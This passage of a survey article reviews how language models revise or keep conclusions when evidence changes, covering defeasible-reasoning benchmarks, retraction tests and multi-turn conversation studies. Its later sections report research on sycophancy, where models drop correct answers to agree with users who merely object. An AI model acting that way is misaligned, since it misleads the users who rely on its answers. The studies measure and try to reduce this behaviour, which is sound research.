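The gap also doesn't prove that a model sticks to its earlier answers. A model that always said "yes", regardless of its earlier answers, would have a gap of 100 points. To distinguish sticking to an answer from a tendency to say "yes", a test would also need cases in which the model has answered "no" and a new fact restores the claim. The bias analysis leaves those cases out.

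With branching categories, five of the nine models became less confident in the correct answer as the update moved further from the claim. In the worst affected, confidence fell by six or seven percentage points with each extra step. Llama-3.1-8B also wrongly changed its answer after about a third of the irrelevant updates.

### Calling evidence damaging but keeping the claim

GPT-5-mini classified a defeating fact as weakening the claim in 95.4 percent of cases, but gave the correct answer about the claim itself in only 20.3 percent. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar pattern. Sadhu and colleagues call this "know-but-don't-output" and suggest that these models understand the evidence but fail to revise their conclusions. An assistant with this problem would agree that engineering works make a delay more likely and still tell Ana that she will arrive on time.

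Llama-3.1-70B may just have been reacting to words like "not." The test also includes negative-sounding updates that make no difference because the claim has already failed when they arrive. The model called 83.9 percent of these "weakening," almost the same share as for facts that did defeat a claim (85.1 percent). GPT-5-mini made this mistake only 7.1 percent of the time, so its labels do seem to reflect some understanding of the evidence.

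The order of the questions also affects accuracy. Models normally answered the question about the claim first, so their answer could help them label the evidence. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for six models, the share of defeating facts that Gemma-4-31B labeled correctly fell from 97.0 to 26.4 percent. For Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning, it fell from 80.3 to 41.4 percent. The bias gap remained, rising to 81.6 points for Qwen3-32B and reaching 25.9 points for Gemma-4-MoE, which had seemed unbiased.

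So for several models, correct labels depended on having judged the claim first. But the six models did not include GPT-5-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, which gave the most striking examples of the pattern. GPT-5-mini is still the best candidate for a model that recognizes damaging evidence but fails to act on it.

Even there, the score may exaggerate how often the model keeps a defeated claim, because when the program computed "no", an answer of "unknown" counts as an error just as "yes" does. In conversations about default rules where the correct answer changed between the beginning and the end, GPT-5-mini finished with its original, now incorrect answer only 2 percent of the time, compared with 43.3 percent for GPT-5.1 and 48.3 percent for Qwen3-32B.

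"Unknown" is sometimes a reasonable answer. An exception to the rule about titanium is an undercutting defeater and doesn't show that the Zibber sinks, so in Reiter's logic the reasoner would have no view on whether it floats. "No" is correct in the test because the question is whether the information supports the claim, but a model could easily take the question to be whether the Zibber floats.

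### Finding where an argument fails

Ana's assistant should be able to take back its "yes" and tell her which part of its reasoning failed and what might repair it. ArgGYM, a test developed by Deveci and colleagues, covers more of these abilities. It uses ASPIC+, a formal system in which arguments are built from premises, strict rules and default rules. Arguments can attack one another, and stated preferences determine which attacks succeed. A program works out which claims survive.

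ArgGYM has twelve tasks. In some, the model analyzes a given set of arguments, for example by listing the steps that support a claim or predicting which claims will change after an update. In others, it changes the set, for example by adding a counterargument that defeats a claim. The program carries out the change and checks whether it has the required effect, so the model doesn't have to match a stored answer. Almost all the problems are written in symbols rather than ordinary language.

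The fixed test contains 1,440 problems at fifteen levels, with longer chains and more interacting arguments at the later levels. Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models, many with several amounts of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of problems that some of these models solved completely, each in its best configuration.

| Model | All levels | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4 | 88.1 | 76.5 |
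| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9 | 76.7 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3 | 58.8 | 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0 | 45.2 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.3 | 42.3 | 16.7 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash solved nearly all the problems in several tasks, but only 57.5 percent in the task of explaining why a claim fails. In this task, the model has to find where the claim's support breaks down and name the arguments responsible. Its partial score on this task, which gives credit for the correct parts of an answer, was 93.6 out of 100.

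Partial scores were often much higher than complete scores. When asked which of several claims stand, Qwen3.5 27B had a partial score of 88.7 but got everything right in only 35.8 percent of problems. Between levels 1–5 and levels 11–15, its partial score fell from 95.1 to 84.5, while the share of problems it got entirely right fell from 72.5 to 10 percent.

Arithmetic accounts for some of this. A model with a 95 percent chance of judging each claim correctly will get all ten claims in a problem right about 60 percent of the time if its errors are independent. With an 85 percent chance, it will get all ten right only about 20 percent of the time. But the errors in ArgGYM weren't independent. Of the 47 combinations of configuration and level range in which a model solved anything, 45 had more complete successes than this calculation predicts, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in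 certain problems.

Those problems seem to be the ones with a difficult structure. Wrong judgments were more common when the chain of reasoning was longer or the claim should have been left undecided, but not when the question contained more claims. One wrong judgment early in a chain of arguments can affect everything that depends on it. Only six of the 11,671 failed answers to the analysis tasks were correct answers in the wrong layout, so formatting was not the cause.

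A mostly correct diagnosis could still lead to bad advice for Ana. Suppose her assistant predicted that the 2:05 would be on time based on both the timetable and Ben's report, and both reasons have since failed. If it gives only the engineering works as the cause, it will tell her to take the 2:05 after all when the works are called off. That advice would be right if the timetable alone is enough to support the prediction, but wrong if the assistant has also failed to account for the timetable being last winter's.

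Scores also varied with the rule for comparing arguments. A "last-link" rule compares arguments by their final uncertain steps, while a "weakest-link" rule compares them by their weakest parts, wherever those occur. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9 percent of the last-link problems and 71.8 percent of the weakest-link ones, but the problems were different, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the rule. Some models did better with the weakest-link rule on particular tasks.

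These results leave out several leading models, so they don't show whether Gemini 3.8 Flash is the best at this kind of reasoning. ArgGYM did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, though it did include OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. DERELAB did not include Claude or Gemini, and its newest OpenAI model was GPT-5.1.

### Proposing the exception

In the tests so far, someone tells the model about the exception, but people often learn only that a default rule has failed and have to find the reason. If several trains have been late this week, Ana's assistant might look for something they have in common. This is abduction, which Russ also used to explain his mother's puzzling reply.

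Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, tested eleven models on this task. An equivalent problem about trains would give the model several days of records showing which trains were expresses, which lines they used, and which arrived on time. It would also state the default rule that a scheduled train is on time unless it is abnormal. The model would have to define "abnormal" with a single rule that accounts for every late train on every day, such as "a train is abnormal if its line is under repair." Calling every train abnormal would meet this requirement, so the test also compares the number of exceptions the rule creates with the smallest possible number.

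The actual problems use letters in place of words like "express." Each of the 600 problems describes several small "worlds" containing nine to twelve objects. Some problems give all the facts. Others leave some out, and the rule must then work for at least one way of filling the gaps or, in the strictest version, for every way. A program checks the proposed rule on the worlds in the problem and on five new ones.

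| Model | Rule works on the worlds shown (%) | Rule works on new worlds (%) | Average size of working rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 62.2 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0 | 69.7 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9 | 80.6 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2 | 82.2 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2 | 24.8 | 65.9 |

The last column counts the symbols and variables in rules that worked on the worlds shown. GPT-5.4's working rules created the fewest unnecessary exceptions on those worlds, but they were long lists of special cases, most of which failed on new worlds. Across models, rules longer than the one used to generate the problem worked on new worlds 28 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for rules of the same length or shorter.

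Missing information made good rules harder to find. Claude Opus 4.6's rules worked on new worlds in 87 percent of problems with complete facts, but in 49 percent of the strictest problems. The rules also tended to include too many exceptions. The models that most often found a working rule marked 1 to 1.5 more objects per world as abnormal than necessary, even on worlds they had seen. In problems with complete facts, this excess was roughly twice as large on new worlds as on those the models had seen.

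Batzoglou collected these answers between January and March 2026 and gave each model one attempt per problem. Unlike an assistant with access to past railway records, the models couldn't test a rule and try again.

### More time to reason

Extended reasoning produced the largest improvement in DERELAB. It reduced Qwen3-32B's bias gap on default rules from 67.0 points to 0.8, and the share of conversations in which the model finished with its outdated original answer from 48.3 to 3.2 percent. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, and its gap on the same problems was 66.8 points, though it had almost no gap with categories. These were the only two configurations with extended reasoning, so the results don't show how often it removes the bias.

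In ArgGYM's broader comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 61.5 percent of problems with low reasoning effort and 82.4 percent with high effort. Gemma 4 31B went from 14.4 to 27.3 percent when Deveci and colleagues turned its reasoning on. More effort did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better at medium effort than at high, and Qwen3.8 27B improved overall but fell from 50.8 to 11.7 percent on one of the two counterargument tasks.

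More reasoning has done little to raise scores on Belief-R. In 2024, asking models to think step by step made no significant difference, and asking them to plan first raised scores by only about one percentage point. In 2026, Qwen3.5-4B scored 49.9 percent with extended reasoning. Longer reasoning can help a model follow a longer chain of stated rules, but the premises in Belief-R don't state that a closed library prevents the student from studying there. A model that reads them as strict rules can reason at length and still not reach the expected answer.

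### Training with checked answers

Because a program can check every ArgGYM answer, Deveci and colleagues could also use the test for training. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on newly generated problems, rewarding complete solutions and giving partial credit on four of the analysis tasks. Its success rate on 1,440 problems not used in training rose from 20.4 to 53.3 percent. On the three hardest levels, which were not included in training, its success rate rose from 6.2 to 38.4 percent.

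Most of the gain came from the tasks in which the model changes a set of arguments so that a claim is accepted or rejected. Its success rate on those tasks rose from 24.4 to 80.0 percent, but on the analysis tasks it rose only from 16.4 to 26.6 percent. Ana's assistant mainly needs analysis, because after the operator's announcement it has to work out which conclusions still follow.

The training helped only slightly with other tests of defeasible reasoning. Scores rose by 1.4 points on LogicNMR and 2.0 on δ-NLI, partly because the trained model more often answered in a form that could be scored. The DEFREASING score did not change, and the Belief-R score went from 49.9 to 49.6 percent, which is no real difference. The trained model did 2.0 points worse on 440 yes-or-no questions about nonmonotonic reasoning from LogicBench, and 6.3 points worse on questions about which rule has priority.

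This kind of training also can't teach a skill if the model never gives a correct answer to reward. In one group of problems, the model had to add preferences under the weakest-link rule to produce a particular outcome. Only 1 of its 2,480 attempts during training earned a reward, and it solved none of them in tests before or after training. Deveci and colleagues trained one model once, so a larger model or a different reward might give different results.

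### Handing the conflict to a symbolic program

Programs have resolved conflicts between default rules since the 1980s, so a language model could translate the conversation into rules and facts, and one of these programs could work out what follows. Wilie and colleagues recommended this approach after their results with Belief-R.

Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, make the case for a reasoning program called s(CASP). Its rules resemble McCarthy's rule about the boat. For Ana, they could be

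on-time(x) if scheduled(x) and not abnormal(x)

abnormal(x) if repair(x)

where "not abnormal(x)" means that the program can't show that x is abnormal. When the operator announces engineering works, the model adds "repair(2:05)" to the facts. The program can now show that the train is abnormal, so it no longer concludes that it will be on time. It also produces the chain of steps behind each answer, which the model can put into ordinary language. Researchers have already built chatbots that combine a language model with s(CASP) in this way, one for carrying out tasks and one for social conversation.

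Other systems have the model write more of the rules. In *LOGicalThought* (2025), the model labels its default rules and specifies which ones override which, in the language of ErgoAI, a reasoning program. The system works with texts such as contracts, where one clause may grant a right unless another takes it away. The model is instructed not to record a derived conclusion as a fact, which avoids the problem in Makinson's example, where saving a default conclusion created a second extension.

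*MultiLogicNMR(er)* (Xiu and Liu, 2025) pairs a language model with a symbolic reasoner for problems that have several extensions, where the answer depends on whether the reasoner is cautious or bold. Deveci and colleagues also describe two systems from 2026. In LLM-ASPIC+, a language model prepares the arguments and an ASPIC+ program resolves the conflicts. ARGUS turns a model's explanation of its own answer into a network of arguments and, when new evidence arrives, calculates the smallest change that would accommodate it.

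A symbolic program applies its rules correctly even when the rules are wrong. In the library example, a model might translate "if she has an essay to finish, she will study late" as a strict rule. The program would then conclude that she will study late even after the closed library is added as a fact. To get the answer most people give, the model must write a default rule and recognize that a closed library is an exception to it, and models fail to recognize such exceptions in Belief-R. But because the rules are written down, someone who wonders why the assistant still expects the student at the library can read them, find the missing exception and add it.

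## Do language models keep a conclusion that still has support?

An assistant that misses an exception keeps a conclusion for too long, but an assistant can also drop a conclusion that still has support. When Ben took back his report about the live board, for example, the assistant's answer to Ana should have stood, because the timetable still supported it. Unlike Doyle's program, a language model keeps no separate record of reasons. It has the text of the conversation, which still contains the withdrawn report and its own earlier answer, and must work out what follows from the rest.

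Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether models can keep a conclusion that still has support. In their simplest task, a model must choose whichever of three candidates has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority, so the model should choose B. The user then withdraws the statement "B has priority" and asks again. The choice now depends on the scores, and B has the highest, so the answer is still B. If A had scored 9 and B 7, the answer should have changed to A.

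### Withdrawing the reason for a correct answer

In each test, the model answers a question, the user withdraws part of the evidence, and the model answers the same question again with the whole conversation in its context. Every problem has two versions, one where the correct answer stays the same and one where it changes, so a model can't succeed by always repeating its first answer or always changing it. Two earlier tests, ReviseQA and DeltaLogic, also remove premises. But as Park and colleagues point out, whenever those tests remove support for an answer, the correct answer changes. A model that drops every conclusion that loses a reason would do well on them.

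The other three datasets adapt existing tests. In bAbI, reports might say that Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden. If the user withdraws the first report, she is still in the garden, but if the user withdraws the second, she is in the kitchen. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, the model judges whether a statement is true, false or unknown. One ProofWriter example gives two facts, that Anne is blue and that Anne is kind, and two rules, that blue people are quiet and that kind people are quiet. If the user withdraws only "Anne is blue," it still follows that she is quiet. If the user withdraws both facts, the answer becomes "unknown."

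Park and colleagues tested ten small and mid-sized open-weight models, with about 4 to 32 billion parameters each. The models gave their second answer either immediately or after writing a brief reason. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Dataset | First answer | Should stay, immediate | Should change, immediate | Should stay, with reason | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
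| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The models almost always chose the right candidate at first, but after the withdrawal they kept that choice less than half the time when it was still correct. The 93.1 percent for answers that should change is less impressive than it looks, because a model that wrongly assumed B was no longer a candidate and chose the best of the others would get all of those cases right and all of the "should stay" cases wrong.

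Results on FOLIO and ProofWriter are harder to interpret because the models often got the original questions wrong too. In both datasets, every answer that should change becomes "unknown," so a model can do well on those cases by answering "unknown" after any withdrawal. Some models probably did this on FOLIO, where average accuracy on those cases was higher than on the original questions. In some "should stay" cases, the withdrawn statement had no bearing on the answer. In one FOLIO example, Milo is an animal because he is a cat, and the user withdraws the premise that Anna is a teacher. The candidate task is therefore the clearest test of whether models keep a conclusion that loses one reason but still has another.

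The averages for that task hide large differences between models.

| Model | Should stay, immediate | Should change, immediate | Should stay, with reason | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 97.8 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.1 | 96.8 | 94.3 | 81.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.7 | 55.8 | 97.5 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.1 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 92.6 | 9.0 | 95.8 |
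| OLMo-3-7B | 0.2 | 98.9 | 60.6 | 99.4 |

Qwen3-14B made the mistake most of the time when it answered immediately and almost never after writing a reason. Writing a reason hardly helped Mistral-7B. It helped Gemma-3-4B on the cases where the conclusion should stay but hurt it on those where the conclusion should change, so Gemma may only have become more inclined to repeat itself. Park and colleagues didn't test today's leading models, and Qwen3-32B had almost no trouble with the task, so the low average is weak evidence of how the leading models would do.

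### How the right answer gets lost

The models' written reasons suggest what went wrong. In one problem, candidate S scored 837 and candidate X scored 774, and the user withdrew S's priority. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B stated the rule correctly but chose X for having "the highest score at 774." They left S out of the comparison, as if losing priority had disqualified it. Llama-3.1-8B repeated the rule without comparing any scores. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B wrote that S still had the highest score and kept S as their choice.

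Park and colleagues deliberately picked a problem that produced many errors. A model's written reason also may not describe how it reached its answer. The wording may have encouraged the mistake, because someone who takes back the reason for a choice and immediately asks who should be chosen seems to expect a different name. Inferring this would be an interactive default, but the models should have overridden it because the rule and the scores were still available to them.

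Qwen3-32B made a different mistake on ProofWriter. In one case where the correct answer had become "unknown," it wrote that the statement could not be derived, then answered "false." In AGM terms, it treated a contraction as a revision. An assistant that made this mistake would respond to Ben's withdrawal by telling Ana that her train will be late.

### Reminders and training

Park and colleagues tested whether instructions would help, giving five of the models prompts such as "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported." For immediate answers, instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy on the "should stay" cases by an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four datasets, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to answer carefully. On the candidate task, the gains were 8.6 and 7.0 points respectively, so any reminder to take care may have produced much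 of the benefit. The comparison with the baseline without instructions is also rough, because that baseline used separately generated first answers.

Another experiment tested which parts of the conversation the models were using. A language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. The researchers blocked attention from the last position in the prompt, where the model begins its answer, to either the original evidence or the model's previous answer. On the "should stay" version of the candidate task, blocking the evidence lowered average accuracy by 12.3 points, while blocking the previous answer raised it by 0.9.

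This doesn't show that the models were going back to the evidence, because the positions in between, such as those holding the withdrawal and the repeated question, could still attend to the evidence and pass information along. Blocking the previous answer had a small average effect, but the results differed widely between models, with a gain of 22.2 points for Qwen3-4B and a loss of 17.9 points for Gemma-3-4B. The unblocked runs also used different software and separately generated first answers, so the blocking may not have caused all of these differences.

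Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on examples of a task, worked far better than instructions. Training on each dataset raised accuracy on its own "should stay" cases by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points. Qwen3-14B went from 17.1 to 99.8 percent on the candidate task. But models trained only on that task gained an average of 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter. Llama-3.1-8B lost 10.8 points on FOLIO, and Gemma-3-4B gained 23.4 there but lost 12.4 on the answers that should change. Most of what the models learned therefore seems specific to the task, rather than a general habit of checking what support remains.

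### When models take back their own mistakes

In these tests the user tells the model what to withdraw, but a model may also make a mistake that nobody points out, even though it knows enough to correct it. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) give the example of a model that answers "Hillary Clinton" when asked to name a politician born in New York City. They kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separate questions, such as where Clinton was born. They then let the model continue writing after its wrong answer to see whether it would take the answer back.

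Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters retracted only 11 to 26 percent of their wrong answers to questions like the one about the politician, and 1.5 to 15 percent when the question asked for a child of a given celebrity or celebrity's parent. Of the answers they did retract, 77 to 99 percent were wrong, depending on the model and dataset.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish true answers from false ones on unrelated questions. On the new answers, the probe was poor at telling which were correct but much better at predicting which the model would retract. They infer that a model usually treats its wrong answer as true while writing it, even though it has the knowledge to reject it. Shifting the internal activity toward "false" made the models retract more than 70 percent of their answers, including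 correct ones, while shifting it toward "true" almost eliminated retractions.

Fine-tuning also helped on questions like the one about the politician. Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26 percent of its wrong answers before fine-tuning and 85 percent after, though the share of its retractions that were justified fell from 90 to 78 percent. Yang and Jia left out models that reason at length, which often correct themselves as they reason.

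### When the user only objects

Suppose Ana replies to the assistant's "yes" with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" She has given it no new fact about the train. If the assistant now changes its answer, it may be showing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) used this kind of objection on 817 factual questions. Gemma-3-4B changed 40.7 percent of its correct answers to incorrect ones, and Llama-3.2-3B changed 51.7 percent. The objections also led Gemma to correct some wrong answers. Across all the questions, 21 percent of its answers went from right to wrong and 11 percent from wrong to right.

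When users object, larger models abandon fewer correct answers for each wrong one they correct. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using plain doubt, claims about experts, expressions of distress and appeals to what other people think. The smallest Qwen model abandoned five correct answers for every wrong one it corrected, while the largest abandoned 0.7. For Llama models the ratio fell from 3.6 to 1.0, at which the user still gains nothing on average by objecting.

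The two studies reached different conclusions about what happens inside the models. Genadi and colleagues traced these reversals to a small number of attention heads that focused on the user's expression of doubt. Adjusting those heads cut Llama's rate of wrong reversals from 51.7 to 25.0 percent. Aamir and Bin Adil found no comparable signal in individual heads, but they did find a broader pattern of activity in models with at least 7 billion parameters. Removing it from one of these models prevented about a quarter of the wrong reversals. The studies used different questions and took their measurements at different points, so neither result refutes the other.

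### Telling evidence from pressure

A model may change its answer just because it was asked twice, so an experiment testing whether it gives in needs a neutral comparison. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a neutral "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of answers, while asserting something false changed 15 to 34 percent. Asking again may also account for part of the drop in accuracy on the candidate task.

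The experiment also has to vary whether the user supplies a reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions on general knowledge, fact checking and arithmetic. When a model's first answer was correct, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" When the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note supporting the correct one. In a third condition, the user gave the note's content as a personal opinion, beginning "I think." The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

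| Model | Right to wrong, no reason given | Wrong to right, reference note | Wrong to right, same note as user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Qwen3-8B was best at distinguishing a reason from a bare objection. The two Llama models gave up correct answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when shown evidence. All four models gave the same information less weight when the user presented it as an opinion. However, the notes always supported the correct answer, so a model that accepted every note would get a perfect score for using evidence. Detecting such a model would require misleading and irrelevant notes.

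A user's bare assertion can be evidence, as when the passenger told Ana that her train was running late. How much it should count depends on what the user is likely to know and how confident the model already was. Suppose the assistant is 90 percent sure that the 2:05 will be on time, which is odds of 9 to 1. Ana says it will be late, and she is twice as likely to say so when a train is going to be late as when it isn't. The odds that it will be on time fall to 9 to 2, or 82 percent, so the assistant should be less confident but keep its answer. If she is reading from the departure board, and so is twenty times as likely to say it when it is true, the odds fall to 9 to 20, or 31 percent, and the assistant should change its answer. *BASIL* (2025) applies this kind of standard to language models by measuring how far their changes in belief depart from what the rules of probability justify.

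An assistant that was only 55 percent sure to begin with should change its answer even after Ana's weaker remark, since its confidence would fall to 38 percent. A fair test of sycophancy therefore has to measure how sure the model was before anyone objected. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, did so by asking each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times and calculating the entropy of the answers:

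H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of runs that chose a given option. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it divides its answers evenly between two options. The researchers then suggested a new, incorrect option and recorded how often the model switched to it.

Averaged across seven models, the switching rate was 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points higher, depending on the subject, for questions on which a model's answers had varied than for those it had always answered the same way. GPT-5.4 switched on 5.5 percent of the economics questions it had always answered the same way and on 21.9 percent of the others. On medical diagnosis, though, its rates were almost equal, at 16.6 and 18.1 percent. Guo and colleagues call switching away from a fully consistent answer "pure sycophancy." But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so consistency doesn't show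 that it knows the answer.

### Leading models under pressure

Newer and larger models hold on to simple facts much better. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with extended reasoning turned off. After the model's first answer, a scripted user pushed one alternative answer three times. On questions with a known answer, the alternative was always wrong. The models ended up accepting it in 1.3 percent of conversations about easily checked facts, but in 29.7 percent of those about hard logic puzzles. The more clues it took to refute the user's answer, the more often the models accepted it.

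On these hard puzzles, a model that could reliably find the solution gave it up only 3.5 percent of the time, while one that could rarely find it accepted the user's answer 35.5 percent of the time. Most of the concessions therefore came from models that could not reliably solve the puzzles. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved almost all of the hard puzzles and never accepted the user's wrong answer. Yang and colleagues tested only these two models at that setting, and Sonnet produced no result on some of the largest problems because it reached its length limit.

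Models sided with the user much more often on personal choices, which have no correct answer, endorsing the user's preferred option in 77 percent of conversations. How the user argued made little difference in any of the tests, though emotional appeals and bad arguments worked slightly less well than repeating the claim.

The user was always wrong on the factual questions and puzzles, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly on them. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, measured how often models gave way to false assertions and how often they accepted corrections. It compared these rates with a condition in which the user asserted nothing. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way least, 6.2 points more often than in the comparison condition, but it also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 resisted false assertions about as well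 and accepted substantially more corrections. An assistant like Gemini 3.8 Flash would rarely give in when Ana merely had doubts about her train, but it might also ignore her when she was right.

Training a model to stand firm can produce this stubbornness. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, its rate of giving way fell by 32.9 points, but its rate of correcting a wrong answer after reading a reference note fell by 53.7 points. Training it to use evidence made it correct itself more often on arithmetic problems, but also give way more often. Training on both skills worked better, yet in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset the two still didn't improve together. The researchers found that many of the same internal components were involved in giving way and in correcting errors, which may be why it is hard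 to reduce the first without weakening the second.

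## Do assistants carry revisions through a long conversation?

Most of the tests so far gave a model some facts, changed one, and immediately asked about the affected conclusion. Even DERELAB, which revealed facts one at a time, asked about the same claim after every update, so each question identified the claim to check. People using an assistant rarely point out which conclusions need checking. They explain a request bit by bit, so the assistant has to infer what they haven't said yet, and they mention news in passing that overturns something they told it months ago.

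### An early guess that sticks

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied requests that arrive in pieces by splitting up complete requests from existing tests. In one complete request, the user asks how long Jay will need to get 60 snowballs ready if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the other facts in later messages.

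An assistant that has been told Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, but not that they melt, can reasonably answer "three hours." It relies on a persistence default, the assumption that a snowball lasts once Jay has made it. Learning that 8 snowballs melt each hour defeats this assumption. Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours, so the assistant has to redo the calculation rather than defend or patch its first answer.

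Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, using another language model to play the user. The simulated user revealed at most one piece of its request per message, choosing whichever piece fitted the conversation. The six kinds of task were writing code, querying databases, calling software functions, solving math problems, describing tables and summarizing documents. On average, the models scored 39 percent lower than when they received the complete request at once. When they received all the pieces as a list in one message, they did about 95 percent as well as with the original request, so rewording wasn't the main cause of the drop.

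Each model tried each request ten times, so the researchers could measure its best performance separately from its reliability. Splitting the request lowered the models' best results by an average of 16 percent but more than doubled the gap between their best and worst results, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues concluded that models answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on their own earlier answers. Two models that reason at length, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. Their replies were longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

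### The case for guessing

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) defend guessing a user's intent early in a conversation. Training rewards models for being helpful and often penalizes evasive replies, so a model given half a request answers the question a typical user would probably be asking. In effect, it applies a default rule about what people want, which is reasonable as long as somebody corrects the wrong guesses.

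The simulated users didn't do that. They supplied the next piece of the request, and Liu and colleagues argue that models took this as acceptance of what they had said. This would be an interactive default. By the usual standards of conversation, someone who hears "three hours" and carries on without objecting has let the answer stand. The simulated users' instructions support this reading. The version adapted for a later test in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the user as "inherently lazy" and asks for only minimal information.

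Liu and colleagues' remedy is a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant answers. It follows a few rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with the corresponding complete requests. One rule is to collect the numbers and details the user supplied and ignore the assistant's replies. The table gives average scores, in percent, on the four kinds of task with right and wrong answers.

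| Model | Complete request | Request in pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(GPT-5.2's four scores for complete requests actually average about 91.) Rewriting recovered a little more than half of each model's loss. Forgetting doesn't seem to have been the problem, because a summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 54.7, and searching earlier messages for relevant facts raised it to 56.5.

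Liu and colleagues also claim that bigger models and better training can't close the gap, since users leave out some of what they want, but their own experiment counts against this. By the last message the user has supplied every piece, and the mediator works from the same conversation as the assistant. It adds only some rules for reading that conversation, and a model could learn those rules. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports training a model in this way to hold back until it has the full request. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on requests given in pieces rose from 44.7 to 71.7 percent, with no mediator and no change in the user.

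### Telling the two explanations apart

The early guess is harmful under both explanations, but they differ on why it lasts. An experiment could test them by changing only the user, who would now point out each wrong guess, for example by saying "No, you're forgetting that snowballs melt." If most of the loss disappeared, Liu and colleagues would be right that the missing correction was to blame. If the models still did badly, the problem would be how they use the conversation. Three studies from the second half of 2026 ran similar tests, but none made exactly this change.

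*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tests conversations in which users state their revisions explicitly, for example by asking for a restaurant in New York and then changing the location to Brooklyn. Each conversation has two revisions, two additions and two changes of task. GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0 to 80.5 percent on math problems, from 80 to 71 on database queries, from 65 to 57 on web research and from 86 to 80 on software engineering. Performance therefore still drops when users state their revisions explicitly. But the scores combine all three kinds of change, and the users were correcting their own earlier statements rather than the assistant's guesses.

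Chen and colleagues' test isolates the effect of revisions. In one task, a chef buys 4 bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound, for a total of $300. In two versions of the conversation, the user proposes partway through to change the number of bags to 2. The user then either accepts the change, which makes the answer $150, or says "Ignore that revision," which leaves it at $300. A third version has two questions about the number of bags but no proposed change. The test has 414 tasks, and the table gives the average accuracy of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

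| How the model received the task | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 91.7 |
| In pieces | 55.4 |
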